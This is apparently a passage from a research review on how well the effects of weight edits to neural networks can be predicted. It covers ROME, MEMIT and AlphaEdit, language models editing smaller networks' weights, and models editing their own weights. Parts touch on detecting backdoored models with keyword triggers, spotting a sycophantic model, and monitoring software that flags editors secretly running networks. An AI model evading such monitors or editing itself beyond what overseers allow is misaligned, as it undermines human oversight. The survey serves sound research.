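Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, which proposes rule-based editing without a language model, tried to connect the disturbance at one layer with the loss of the whole network. Yao's edit removes u completely and then restores the average output along u, so that only the variation around the average is lost. For one direction, the expected increase in loss is at most

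(M/2)·uᵀΣu + M·√(tr Σ · uᵀΣu)

Here Σ is measured around the average output, tr Σ is the sum of its diagonal, and M is an upper limit on how sharply the loss can curve as the output changes. With M = 1, the bound in the example above is 3.7 for removing (0, 1) and 8.2 for removing (0.6, 0.8). Nobody knows M for a real network, so the bound can rank edits by risk but can't predict how much damage each will do.

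Yao tested the ranking on 84 edits to DINOv2, an image-recognition model with 12 layers. The correlation between predicted risk and the measured increase in loss was 0.498. The formula was good at flagging very harmful edits, giving high risks to layers 7 to 10, where edits lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 8.5 to 11.3 percentage points. But combining the predicted risk with a measure of how clearly each layer separates faulty from normal behaviour led to the same choice of layer as using that measure alone.

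A direct edit may not even have its intended effect. Yao removed a direction from one layer of Qwen3-8B to stop the model from continuing repeated patterns in its prompt, but the model still continued them 91.7% of the time, down from 100%. Attention in several parts of the network produces this behaviour, so the rest of the network still produced it after the edit.

### Facts that should have changed too

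If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, some of the model's other answers should change and others should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called the required changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They wrote logical rules for 54 relations, such as sibling and capital, and used them to generate test questions for thousands of edits. They counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the unedited model knew the relevant facts. The table shows ROME's results on GPT-2 XL for four kinds of question.

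| Example, after giving Prince a new brother | Should the answer change? | Correct after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the new brother's sibling? | Yes | 26.5 |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes | 37.9 |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Prince's record label? | Yes | 37.7 |
| Who is Prince's mother? | No | 37.6 |

The result in the last row is the most damaging, because the model had answered those questions correctly before the edit. It also fits the formula, which applies most of the correction to every question about Prince.

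The first three rows are harder to explain by formula, because logic can be used to work out which answers should change but not which ones will. Predicting that the linked facts would stay the same would also have been unreliable. Among 200 failures after ROME edits to a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, the model kept the old answer in only 20.5%. It avoided answering in 45% and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. The subject's popularity also mattered a great deal. In GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about well-known subjects.

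These models are old, and ROME did better on the larger ones. But lack of reasoning ability doesn't explain the failures, because the same LLaMA model could work out many of the consequences of a new fact when the fact was in its prompt. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and put the fact after the words "Imagine that", the model scored 29 percentage points higher on average than it did with ROME.

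One way to predict ripples is the first-order forecast from calculus. If a small step changes the weights by −η times the gradient of the loss on fact A, the loss on fact B changes by about −η times the dot product of the two facts' gradients, so facts with similar gradients should change together. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) calls this similarity GradSim and compares it with how well edits spread to related facts. On unwanted changes, *ChainEdit* (2025) describes work that found edits are more likely to disturb facts whose internal representations are similar to those of the edited fact. Before an edit, both measures can rank a given list of facts by how likely each is to change.

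### Many edits at once

ROME was a tool for studying single facts. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. The change to one matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, R holds the correction each one needs, and C₀ represents the existing keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME insists that the new fact comes out exactly right, while MEMIT accepts a compromise between new facts and old ones.

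MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and editing one layer alters the input to all the later ones. The program calculates each layer's change with a formula, but it first has to run the partly edited model again to measure the effect of the earlier edits.

After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME instead, it gave 21.0% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%.

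MEMIT made all those edits in one batch, but real corrections arrive over time. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, the model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse. The model also lost earlier edits, though just over a third as many as with ROME.

### A guarantee and its limits

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out such damage mathematically in *AlphaEdit*. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix P then removes every part of the edit that acts along the other directions, so that

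(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns the same values as before for all the sampled facts. In practice the equation holds only approximately, because few directions are entirely unused and the method accepts any whose measured use falls below a small threshold.

Protecting some keys can increase an edit's effect on others, as a three-dimensional example shows. Suppose the protected keys use only the first two coordinates and the new fact has the key (1, 1, 0.1). The edit can act only through the third coordinate, where the new key is just 0.1, so it has to be ten times as strong there to deliver the whole correction. An unprotected key (0, 0, 1) would then receive ten times the correction meant for the new fact. AlphaEdit also penalises large changes, which reduces this effect, but its guarantee doesn't cover keys outside the sample.

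AlphaEdit was still a large improvement over MEMIT. After 2,000 sequential edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. But despite AlphaEdit's guarantee, the model preferred the correct answer less often on similar subjects, down from 89.5% to 67.9%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced these results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the new answer to the old one. A model choosing at random would score 50.

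| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

All four models had dropped to chance by 5,000 edits. Mathematically, a limit must exist, because the protected keys leave a limited number of free directions and every edit uses some of them up. But this doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or a fault in the measurement.

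The damage went well beyond facts. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Someone editing only facts would have little reason to test refusals.

AlphaEdit also failed on some newer models. After 2,000 edits, Gemma 2 2B ranked the new answer above the old one only 45.3% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan think the likely cause is that Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward part before adding it to the hidden state, so the actual change to the hidden state differs from the one the formula calculated. Someone editing the model could spot this problem in advance by checking its design.

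### Tests that miss the damage

Checking whether a model prefers one answer to another is a lenient test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter one, using questions that a model had originally got wrong. Earlier tests had often supplied the correct tokens as the model answered. If the right answer was "Horacio Coppola" and the model began with a different name, the test still fed it "Horacio" and gave it credit for producing "Coppola" next. These tests also cut the reply off at the length of the right answer, which hid anything false that followed.

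Without this help, the average success rate of six methods on Llama 2 7B fell from about 96% under the usual procedure to 38.5%. ROME scored 58.5%, slightly below the 61.1% for a simple form of fine-tuning. Two newer methods fell from above 98% to 1.2% and 21.6%, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added false information. These figures are for single edits, and average success was about 10% after 1,000 edits in sequence.

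Suresh and Hariharan also found that after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, their models had excellent scores for preferring the new answers but wrote incoherent text. A fault in the published code may be partly responsible, since replacing one function improved the unedited models' text but not the edited models' text.

### What to calculate and what to test

After editing a single matrix, an editor can calculate the change at that layer for any prompt whose hidden states they have recorded. They could do this for a million prompts, then test the edited model on those with the largest changes. This should have revealed ROME's effect on other facts about the same subject. Formulas can also show that certain keys are safe and, as in Yao's experiment, that some layers are much riskier than others.

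No formula predicted which consequences of a new fact a model would adopt, when repeated edits would make it collapse, or that editing would make its refusals less reliable. Researchers found these effects by running the edited models, and found some of them late because the usual tests were too narrow or too easy.

Edits close to the output are the easiest to predict because few or no layers come after them. The final matrix turns the last hidden state into scores for each token, so the effect of editing it on those scores can be calculated exactly. Yao wrote 32 facts into Qwen3-8B by editing this matrix. The edited model gave 87.5% of the new answers and left 90.6% of neighbouring ones intact, while a ROME-style edit gave 96.9% of the new answers but left 65.6% of neighbouring ones intact. However, the edit with the most predictable effects generalised least. When Yao introduced 16 invented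 names and asked about them in reworded questions, the final-matrix edit got none right, whereas a LoRA adapter got 43.8%. These samples are small.

Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, stores new facts as records outside the weights. A record raises the score of a stored answer only if the subject's name appears in the last 64 tokens and the hidden state closely matches a stored key. After 10,000 facts were added, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly and gave the same answer as before to 98.2% of unrelated ones. With fine-tuning or LoRA, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the facts, and its ability to predict ordinary text was ruined. Anyone can check in advance whether a record will act on a given prompt, but a record about Prince does nothing when a question leaves out his name.

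## What happens when a strong model edits a smaller network's weights

The editing methods in the previous section used formulas that people had worked out in advance. In November 2026, researchers began letting a strong language model choose which weights of a smaller network to change. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported eight such experiments with GPT-6 Astra in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They use the term "weight-space programming" for when a language model reads and writes a network's weights by reasoning, and sometimes by writing code, but without gradient training.

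What we can learn about prediction from these experiments depends on what Astra had to work with. If it couldn't run the changed network, it had to predict the effects of its edits, even if it never wrote a prediction down. If it had 50 test runs, each covering a whole batch of problems, it could try many edits and keep the best. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) sorts the experiments by what Astra had to work with, while *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts them by the strength of their evidence.

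| Task | Number of weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | The weights as text | 3 of 3 correct |
| Name the language a text model was trained on | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | The weights as text and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
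| Write networks for three arcade games | 20,000 | The rules of the game | Beat the best trained network in one game |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 test runs | Beat trained networks |
| Pick out a flattering model | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Python and 50 test runs | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 270M at maths | 270 million | Python and 50 test runs | Score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7% |

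### Naming a game from its weights

The game-playing networks took a 10 by 10 grid as input, and Astra's prompt listed which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Astra could infer that one network played Breakout because the weights for the player lay along the bottom row, where the paddle moves.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated this test three times each with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and both models named all four games every time. When they shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the models must have been using the weights. A single success can mislead, though. Goworek and colleagues found that a much smaller model was right in only 50 of 132 runs, although Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, had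 reported that it could do the same.

The blogger Sean Goedecke objected that people can read these weights too. A few lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap that reveals the layout of each game. This works because the weights from an input that is never active get no gradient during training, so they stay small. The heatmap therefore shows where each kind of object appeared during training.

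To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games, two of which they designed. Astra found the layout every time. It recognised Whac-A-Mole from its nine holes, but wrongly inferred that the player hits a mole by stepping on it rather than by choosing the "do nothing" action. In another game, it never detected that a spaceship was firing the objects the player had to dodge. In the third, it worked out what an unusual action did in only one of three runs. These errors matter for prediction because someone planning an edit needs to know what each part of the network does, not just where it is active.

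In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) argues that such reading of weights relies on simple arithmetic near the network's input and output, and on familiarity with public datasets. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. The model correctly inferred that one network had received only about three training updates. With 90% confidence, it also correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photos of animals and vehicles, as the training data for one network.

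Ahmed then reordered that network's outputs, so that the vehicles were no longer in their usual places. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it assumed the usual order, so every pair of classes it described was wrong. Its best guess was CIFAR-10 even when the weights were shuffled, and it gave the same answer for networks trained on fast food. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on animal photos.

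Ahmed does not claim to refute Takehi and colleagues, since the audit tested a different model and did not involve edits. The new games also partly address Ahmed's concern, because Astra could not have seen those networks before. But Astra relied on familiar examples there too. It called the spaceship game Frogger in all three runs, although it described the game almost correctly.

### Writing a network without running it

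For the arcade games, Astra received the rules and source code and wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply. Its Breakout network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same design that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps. Astra's network scored 53 in Asterix, compared with 55 for the trained network, and 53 in Seaquest, compared with 89. The Breakout result probably overstates Astra's advantage, because well-tuned training has produced scores above 600 elsewhere.

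Goworek and colleagues got Breakout scores of 514, 550 and 307 from three new attempts. They also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, which exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515, while the network written for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on the altered versions. Astra was therefore not copying a network from memory.

The model wrote a program in the form of a network. The first layer computes where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle there. Only 815 of the weights are nonzero, and many are so large that the neurons act as on-off switches. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated this network back into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

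In a sense, this is perfect prediction of behaviour from weights. But trained networks don't work like this, and few tasks can be solved by such a simple program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training the same network gives 96.7%.

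Maier pointed out that Takehi and colleagues had not compared the networks with the same strategies written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison, and the code scored higher for every model. Some earlier models could write the code but not the weights. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports similar results for unpublished games, where the written networks also worked on new levels. However, one network lost most of its success after a single ordinary training update. Knowing exactly what these weights do is little help in predicting the effects of changing them.

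### Repairing a network in one try

The car experiment is more relevant to prediction, because Astra edited a network that somebody else had trained. The car had to back up before jumping over a strip, and it had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra read the weights and a record of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights without tools or test runs. After the edit, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts.

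Astra must have predicted at least the direction of this effect, since it could not try several edits and pick one. But as Maier notes, this is one edit on one task. It is also unclear how much of the trained network Astra had to understand, because it could have overwritten the old behaviour with a simple new rule.

The Go experiment suggests that test runs help Astra write a stronger network. The network it wrote without test runs won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size. The one it wrote with 50 test runs won 70% to 79%. Astra wrote only one network for each number of test runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

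### The Qwen edit, step by step

The best-known result is the improvement of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on practice problems. It proceeded as follows:

1. It read Qwen's answers to practice problems and found that the model often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of space.
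2. It wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction u in the hidden states that goes with looping.
3. It looked for places where an edit along this direction would help, and settled on 64 neurons in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19.
4. It subtracted multiples of u from the output weights of these neurons, which changed 131,072 numbers, or 0.016% of the model.

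Astra had help finding the problem. The prompt had mentioned looping as a possible issue, according to ZhiW (2026), writing for a group at the University of California San Diego in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. Qwen's documentation also warns about looping.

The immediate effect of the edit is easy to calculate. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and the edit subtracts cⱼu from its output weights, the layer's output changes by

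−(Σⱼ cⱼaⱼ)u

ZhiW argues that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique that adds a vector to a model's hidden states. The edit always pushes the layer's output in the same direction, but the push grows with the activity of the chosen neurons. This differs slightly from removing a direction, where the push depends on how much of that direction is already in the output.

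The share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on easier school maths problems. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, also rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had been working on maths.

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removes an obstacle and does not add mathematical ability. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis in which Curtis Pyke found a much smaller gain with other sampling settings. Maier adds that nobody had compared the edit with simpler ways of stopping the loops.

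The prediction that a model which stops looping would answer more questions correctly was reasonable, and this part of the prediction was correct. Choosing which weights to change, and by how much, was harder. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that Astra spent about eight hours and 28 test runs on this choice, which a standard optimisation method could make in minutes. More test runs did not always lead to a better edit. With ten runs, Astra raised the IFEval score to 49.0%, but with 25 it reached only 39.9%, with a MATH-500 score of 14.1%.

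Honnibal mainly objects that the summary of the work makes separate methods look like one ability. A single method that could both write a small network from scratch and improve a large one would suggest a deep understanding of weights. Astra read raw numbers in the experiments with small networks, but it used Python in every experiment with a language model, and it also needed test runs to improve Qwen. Goedecke similarly argues that Astra took the steps a human researcher would have taken.

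Goworek and colleagues accept much of this criticism, but reply that a model doesn't have to outdo human researchers to be useful. Inspecting a network's internals involves a lot of repetitive work that a model could take over. Honnibal's distinction still matters for prediction, because a human researcher who followed Astra's steps would have needed the test runs too.

### What Astra could not fix or find

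Astra barely improved Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops. With up to 50 test runs, Astra raised the model's accuracy on maths only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Its success with Qwen therefore depended on Qwen having a fault that one direction could largely correct.

In another experiment, Astra had to identify which of two versions of Gemma had learned to flatter users. It failed in all four attempts when it could only analyse the weights. When Takehi and colleagues showed it how the models' attention moved between words in texts it chose, it identified the right version in all three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

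Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find harmful changes by reading weights as text. They trained two language models with 190 million weights each, one of them on data that taught it to write gibberish whenever a keyword appeared. Astra identified this model in all ten runs. When the harmful data came only at the end of training, Astra was right in seven of ten runs, which could be luck. It also picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 cases.

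Astra could sometimes tell that a weight change was suspicious, but it never found the keyword or described what the changed models would do. The trained adapters discussed earlier in the report had similar trouble with triggers, but they could name the behaviour.

### Sixteen more searches

Takehi and colleagues ran only one search, with 50 test runs on Qwen, so their result doesn't show how reliably Astra finds good edits. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 searches on two Qwen models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights. In each search, Astra could make up to 50 requests to collect the model's answers or record its hidden states and token probabilities on given texts.

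For each of 14 searches, the table shows the best gain found on practice questions and the selected candidate's gain on held-out questions, both in percentage points. An asterisk means that Astra rejected the edit and kept the original weights.

| Subject | 0.8B, practice | 0.8B, held-out | 9B, practice | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.75 | 29.45 | 29.69 | −0.35* |
| Graduate-level science questions | 13.67 | 4.42 | 6.25 | 1.01* |
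| Medicine | 17.19 | 0.24* | 6.82 | −1.11* |
| General knowledge | 7.94 | 0.90* | 4.63 | −0.74* |
| Following instructions | 43.75 | 36.72 | 13.89 | 1.85 |
| University science problems | 29.76 | 17.11 | 12.50 | 3.03 |
| Scientific programming | 38.89 | 0.00 | 16.67 | 1.54 |

The gain was smaller on held-out questions than on practice questions in every case, as one would expect after picking the best of many edits. In maths, for example, the larger model gained 29.69 points on practice questions and lost 0.35 on held-out ones. The practice gain is a poor guide to the held-out result here, because the unedited model already got 97.70% of the held-out questions right and had almost no room to improve.

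Astra's final decisions were much more reliable than the practice scores. None of the eight edits it kept in these searches lowered the held-out score, and none of the six it rejected would have raised it by much more than a point. But Astra made these decisions after further tests on new practice questions, so they show that it can judge test results well but not that it can predict the effects of edits.

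Two further searches on maths with the smaller model gained 5.00 and 27.30 points, compared with 29.45 in the first. All three ended with edits to the same matrix in layer 23. The best edit changed 1,023 numbers and the worst changed about a million. Part of the difference in gains may come from the instructions, because the search that gained 5.00 points was told to concentrate on loops for the first 46 of its 50 requests.

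### How the best maths edit came about

Hu and colleagues published all 50 requests from their best maths search. Astra first tested seven other edits on 48 questions, six of which the original model answered correctly. Five of the edits raised the score by at most four questions, which could easily be chance. The other two lowered it, one of them to a single correct answer.

The eighth edit raised the score to 18. To make it, Astra built a direction u from the difference between words that express doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe", and words that move an argument forward, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then subtracted u from the output weights of neuron 507. If a is the list of neuron activations and W the original matrix, the edited layer adds

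Wa − a₅₀₇u

to the hidden state. The edit just before it, the most harmful of the seven, had redirected a different neuron in the same layer.

Astra then checked its explanation. At full strength, the edit gave 20 correct answers out of 48, compared with ten for a random direction of the same length, four when the neuron was silenced, and none when the direction was reversed. This is good evidence that the chosen direction matters. Astra chose the strength by trial and error. With longer answers allowed, strengths from 0.5 to 2 gave 22, 25, 28, 21 and 18 correct answers, so Astra kept the strength of 1, which gave 28.

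It tested the finished edit on 1,152 new practice questions. The smaller network answered 126 correctly before the edit and 484 after it; 377 answers changed from wrong to right, and 19 changed from right to wrong. The network solved none of 64 harder competition problems before or after the edit.

Astra had to show that changing a component has the effect it predicted, and to explain at the end why it expected its edit to help. It didn't have to give an expected score before each test. Hu and colleagues' log shows a sensible search, but it therefore can't show how often Astra correctly predicted what an edit would do.

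### Edits that helped with other tasks

The maths edit to the smaller model also raised its scores by 3.03 points on graduate-level science questions, 12.18 on following instructions and 20.10 on university science problems. The last gain is larger than the 17.11 points from the edit Astra made specifically for university science problems.

The same thing happened twice with the larger model. Its instruction-following edit scored slightly higher on university science problems than its science edit did, and the science edit scored slightly higher on following instructions. Both differences are under half a point, so they may be noise.

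A likely reason for the transfer is that several of the edits help the model finish its answers. The larger model's instruction-following edit reduced the number of truncated answers from 58 to 2 in one set of 1,920 practice answers. Someone who knew this could have predicted that the benefits would spread to other tasks, but Hu and colleagues do not report that Astra did so. The transfer was also uneven. For example, the smaller model's maths edit did not improve its scientific programming.

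### WeightBench: spotting edits that cannot work

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 tasks that limits how often an editor can run the network. Software monitors the editor's calculations and flags attempts to run the network secretly. An edit scores lower if it makes the network worse at other things, and a drop of ten percentage points reduces the score by 20%.

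Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall. On the 38 tasks that it and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol both attempted, Claude scored 0.546 and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.568. Both models were good at writing small networks from scratch (0.829 for Claude and 0.863 for GPT-6.1-sol) but much worse at repairing existing ones (0.404 and 0.571), although GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the repair tasks. Marasini and colleagues gave a zero to every run their software flagged until someone could review it, so the true scores may be higher.

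In one group of tasks, the editor has to predict whether an edit could succeed at all or whether the network lacks the necessary knowledge. Stopping a model from looping may reveal maths ability it already has, as with Qwen, but a small edit can't teach it a subject it never learned. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.492 on these tasks, about the same as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260. There were only five such tasks, but the results suggest that strong models can't yet tell from the weights whether an edit could work.

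### WeightCode: procedures that work on new networks

In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write a program that measures a network and then calculates an edit for it. Claude could inspect the network, run it, and have up to eight candidate edits scored on separate data.

One network had learned to follow commands such as "walk" and "look" in many combinations, but its training data included "jump" only on its own. Claude moved the network's internal representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for jumping. These edits changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on new combinations with "jump" from 0% to 99.8%. The old commands still worked.

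In another case, Claude improved an image classifier's accuracy on noisy pictures. It found neurons that were almost unused on clean images and rewrote them to detect the shift that noise causes in the hidden states and subtract it. The net gain, which combines the changes in accuracy on noisy and clean images, was 31.75 points. When Li and colleagues withheld the weight values and the network's outputs, leaving Claude only the code, the examples and the eight checks, the net gain was 10.78 points. Information about this network therefore made a large difference, though they ran only one session of each kind.

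They also ran the finished program on five other networks of the same design, trained separately. It calculated a new edit for each network, without help from Claude or further selection, and accuracy on noisy images rose by 27.6 to 30.5 points. On average, ten such programs achieved between 83% and 110% of their original gains on new networks. Copying the original weight change to the new networks had almost no effect.

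This is some of the best evidence that the effect of an edit to a trained network can be known before anyone runs the edited network. After one success, someone could have predicted roughly how much each new network would improve. That prediction would rest on past experiments as well as on understanding, and would hold only for similar networks.

An edit written for the original network could also fail on a network that somebody had already edited. A program for low-contrast pictures, written for the original classifier, reused two neurons because they were inactive on clean images. In a classifier that already had the noise edit, those neurons were correcting the noise, and the second edit broke the classifier's answers on 1,224 of 4,000 noisy images. When Claude wrote a contrast program for the already edited network, with access to the first edit's code, it avoided those neurons in all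 six sessions.

Language models can also edit another model's weights to reproduce the effect of examples in a prompt. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), four strong models edited a weaker model's weights. They usually measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's hidden state, then edited its weights to produce the same shift without the examples. As in the noise experiment, the editors based their edits on measurements of the unchanged network.

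### Forecasts written down before the test

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) reports the clearest test of explicit forecasts. A language model received a table of data and had to write the weights of a small network that would predict one column from the others, without running code or trying the network. It also had to state the range in which it expected the network's score to fall. Garrido Merchán recorded a digital fingerprint of each file before scoring to make any later change detectable.

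The models had to find a pattern in the data and turn it into weights, so this was harder than writing a network for a game with known rules. The table shows how often the actual score fell within the predicted range, and the average score on nine problems that all four models completed. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Scores within the predicted range | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 of 18 | 0.785 |
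| Grok 4.7 | 20 of 24 | 0.931 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 of 19 | 0.925 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 24 | 0.643 |

Two of the models predicted their networks' scores well, although counting how often a score falls within the predicted range favours models that give wide ranges. Writing good networks did not guarantee good predictions. Claude Opus 5 wrote networks about as good as Grok's, but its predictions were right less than half the time, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually predicted scores far too high. It predicted that one network would score between 0.76 and 0.82, but the network scored −0.66, which is worse than it would have scored by always guessing the average.

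The larger errors show that a model can understand a mechanism and still misjudge its effect. On a problem with two intertwined spirals, Claude Opus 5 identified the weakness of its design in advance, but expected 72% to 85% accuracy and got 57.5%. On another problem, it predicted a score between 0.85 and 0.93 and got 0.51, because it had looked for patterns in one column at a time and missed those that involved two.

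These are real forecasts, but they are about networks the models had just written, with at most eight neurons between input and output. Predicting the effect of an edit to a trained language model is much harder, because the editor didn't design the rest of the network. The same procedure would still work there. In a search like Hu and colleagues', Astra could write down the score it expects before each request to test an edit, without using any of its 50 requests.

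## What happens when a model edits its own weights

GPT-6 Astra needed test runs to find good edits to a smaller model. A model that edits itself might need fewer if it had privileged access to its own workings. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, 20 test runs and tools to examine itself. Ling and colleagues put the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B into an automatic loop that tested its edits and kept those that scored well. Both models got better at maths, mainly because they finished more of their answers.

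### One session, turn by turn

In each turn of a session, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a short rationale and took one action. It could either run Python code on its weights or use one of its test runs, to answer a batch of practice problems or to record its hidden states. Software blocked it from using gradients. Its edits applied only to a copy used in the test runs, so Qwen always reasoned with its original weights.

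The session began with Qwen's graded answers to 256 practice problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. It had got 18.8% right and run out of tokens on 80.5%, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. Qwen concluded that its reasoning was sound and that its problem was failing to stop. It went on as follows:

1. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and found a clear difference at layer 56 of 64. In turn 9, it proposed removing the direction of this difference from what the layer writes.
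2. A small paired test in turn 12 favoured the edit, but another in turn 16 did not.
3. Until turn 27, it tried other edits at layers 56 and 48, at one point strengthening the direction instead of weakening it. One test showed a single answer corrected and six spoiled.
4. In turn 30, it guessed that the trouble might start earlier in the network. It read layers 0 to 32, saw that the difference grew with depth, and decided to try a very small edit at layer 8.
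5. It estimated a new direction at layer 8 from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of it from the layer's two output matrices.
6. It spent its last three test runs on this edit, using 20, 30 and 39 problems. Accuracy rose by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points, and Qwen submitted the edit.

Qwen predicted that the late-layer edits would help, but most of them did harm. Layer 56 was a natural place to look because the difference was large there, but a long, unfinished answer can cause a large difference rather than result from it. The move to layer 8 was a guess with little support from the readings, which showed a smaller difference in early layers.

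The edit may have survived partly because it was mild. By the formula for removing a direction, removing 5% of it causes 1/400 of the average squared disturbance that removing all of it would. Unlike Astra in the best maths search by Hu and colleagues, Qwen did not compare its edit with a random direction, so its tests show that the edit helped but not that this particular direction mattered.

Fan and colleagues then tested the edit on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Only the edited model was right on 289 answers, and only the original was right on 247. If the edit did nothing, a lead at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The gain in Qwen's own tests had been 7.3 points, though the shorter limit makes the two figures hard to compare.

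An earlier session used the longer limit throughout. Tests were slow, and Qwen completed only seven of its 20 runs. It found that its hidden states in one looping answer returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens, which the researchers confirmed. It took the difference between this answer and a finished one as the direction of the loop, and removed half of that direction from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems that Qwen had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, so Qwen decided to withdraw it. Qwen had described the failure accurately, but that wasn't enough to predict which edit would fix it.

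### Eight more sessions

Fan and colleagues next ran eight sessions with a safeguard. Before Qwen could submit an edit, software tested it on 256 practice problems kept out of the session, and Qwen then decided whether to go ahead. Qwen withdrew in five sessions. In three it had found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the test showed a gain of only 0.2 points, well within random variation. The table shows the three edits it submitted, with gains in percentage points.

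| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forgetting bias raised by 3 in seven layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
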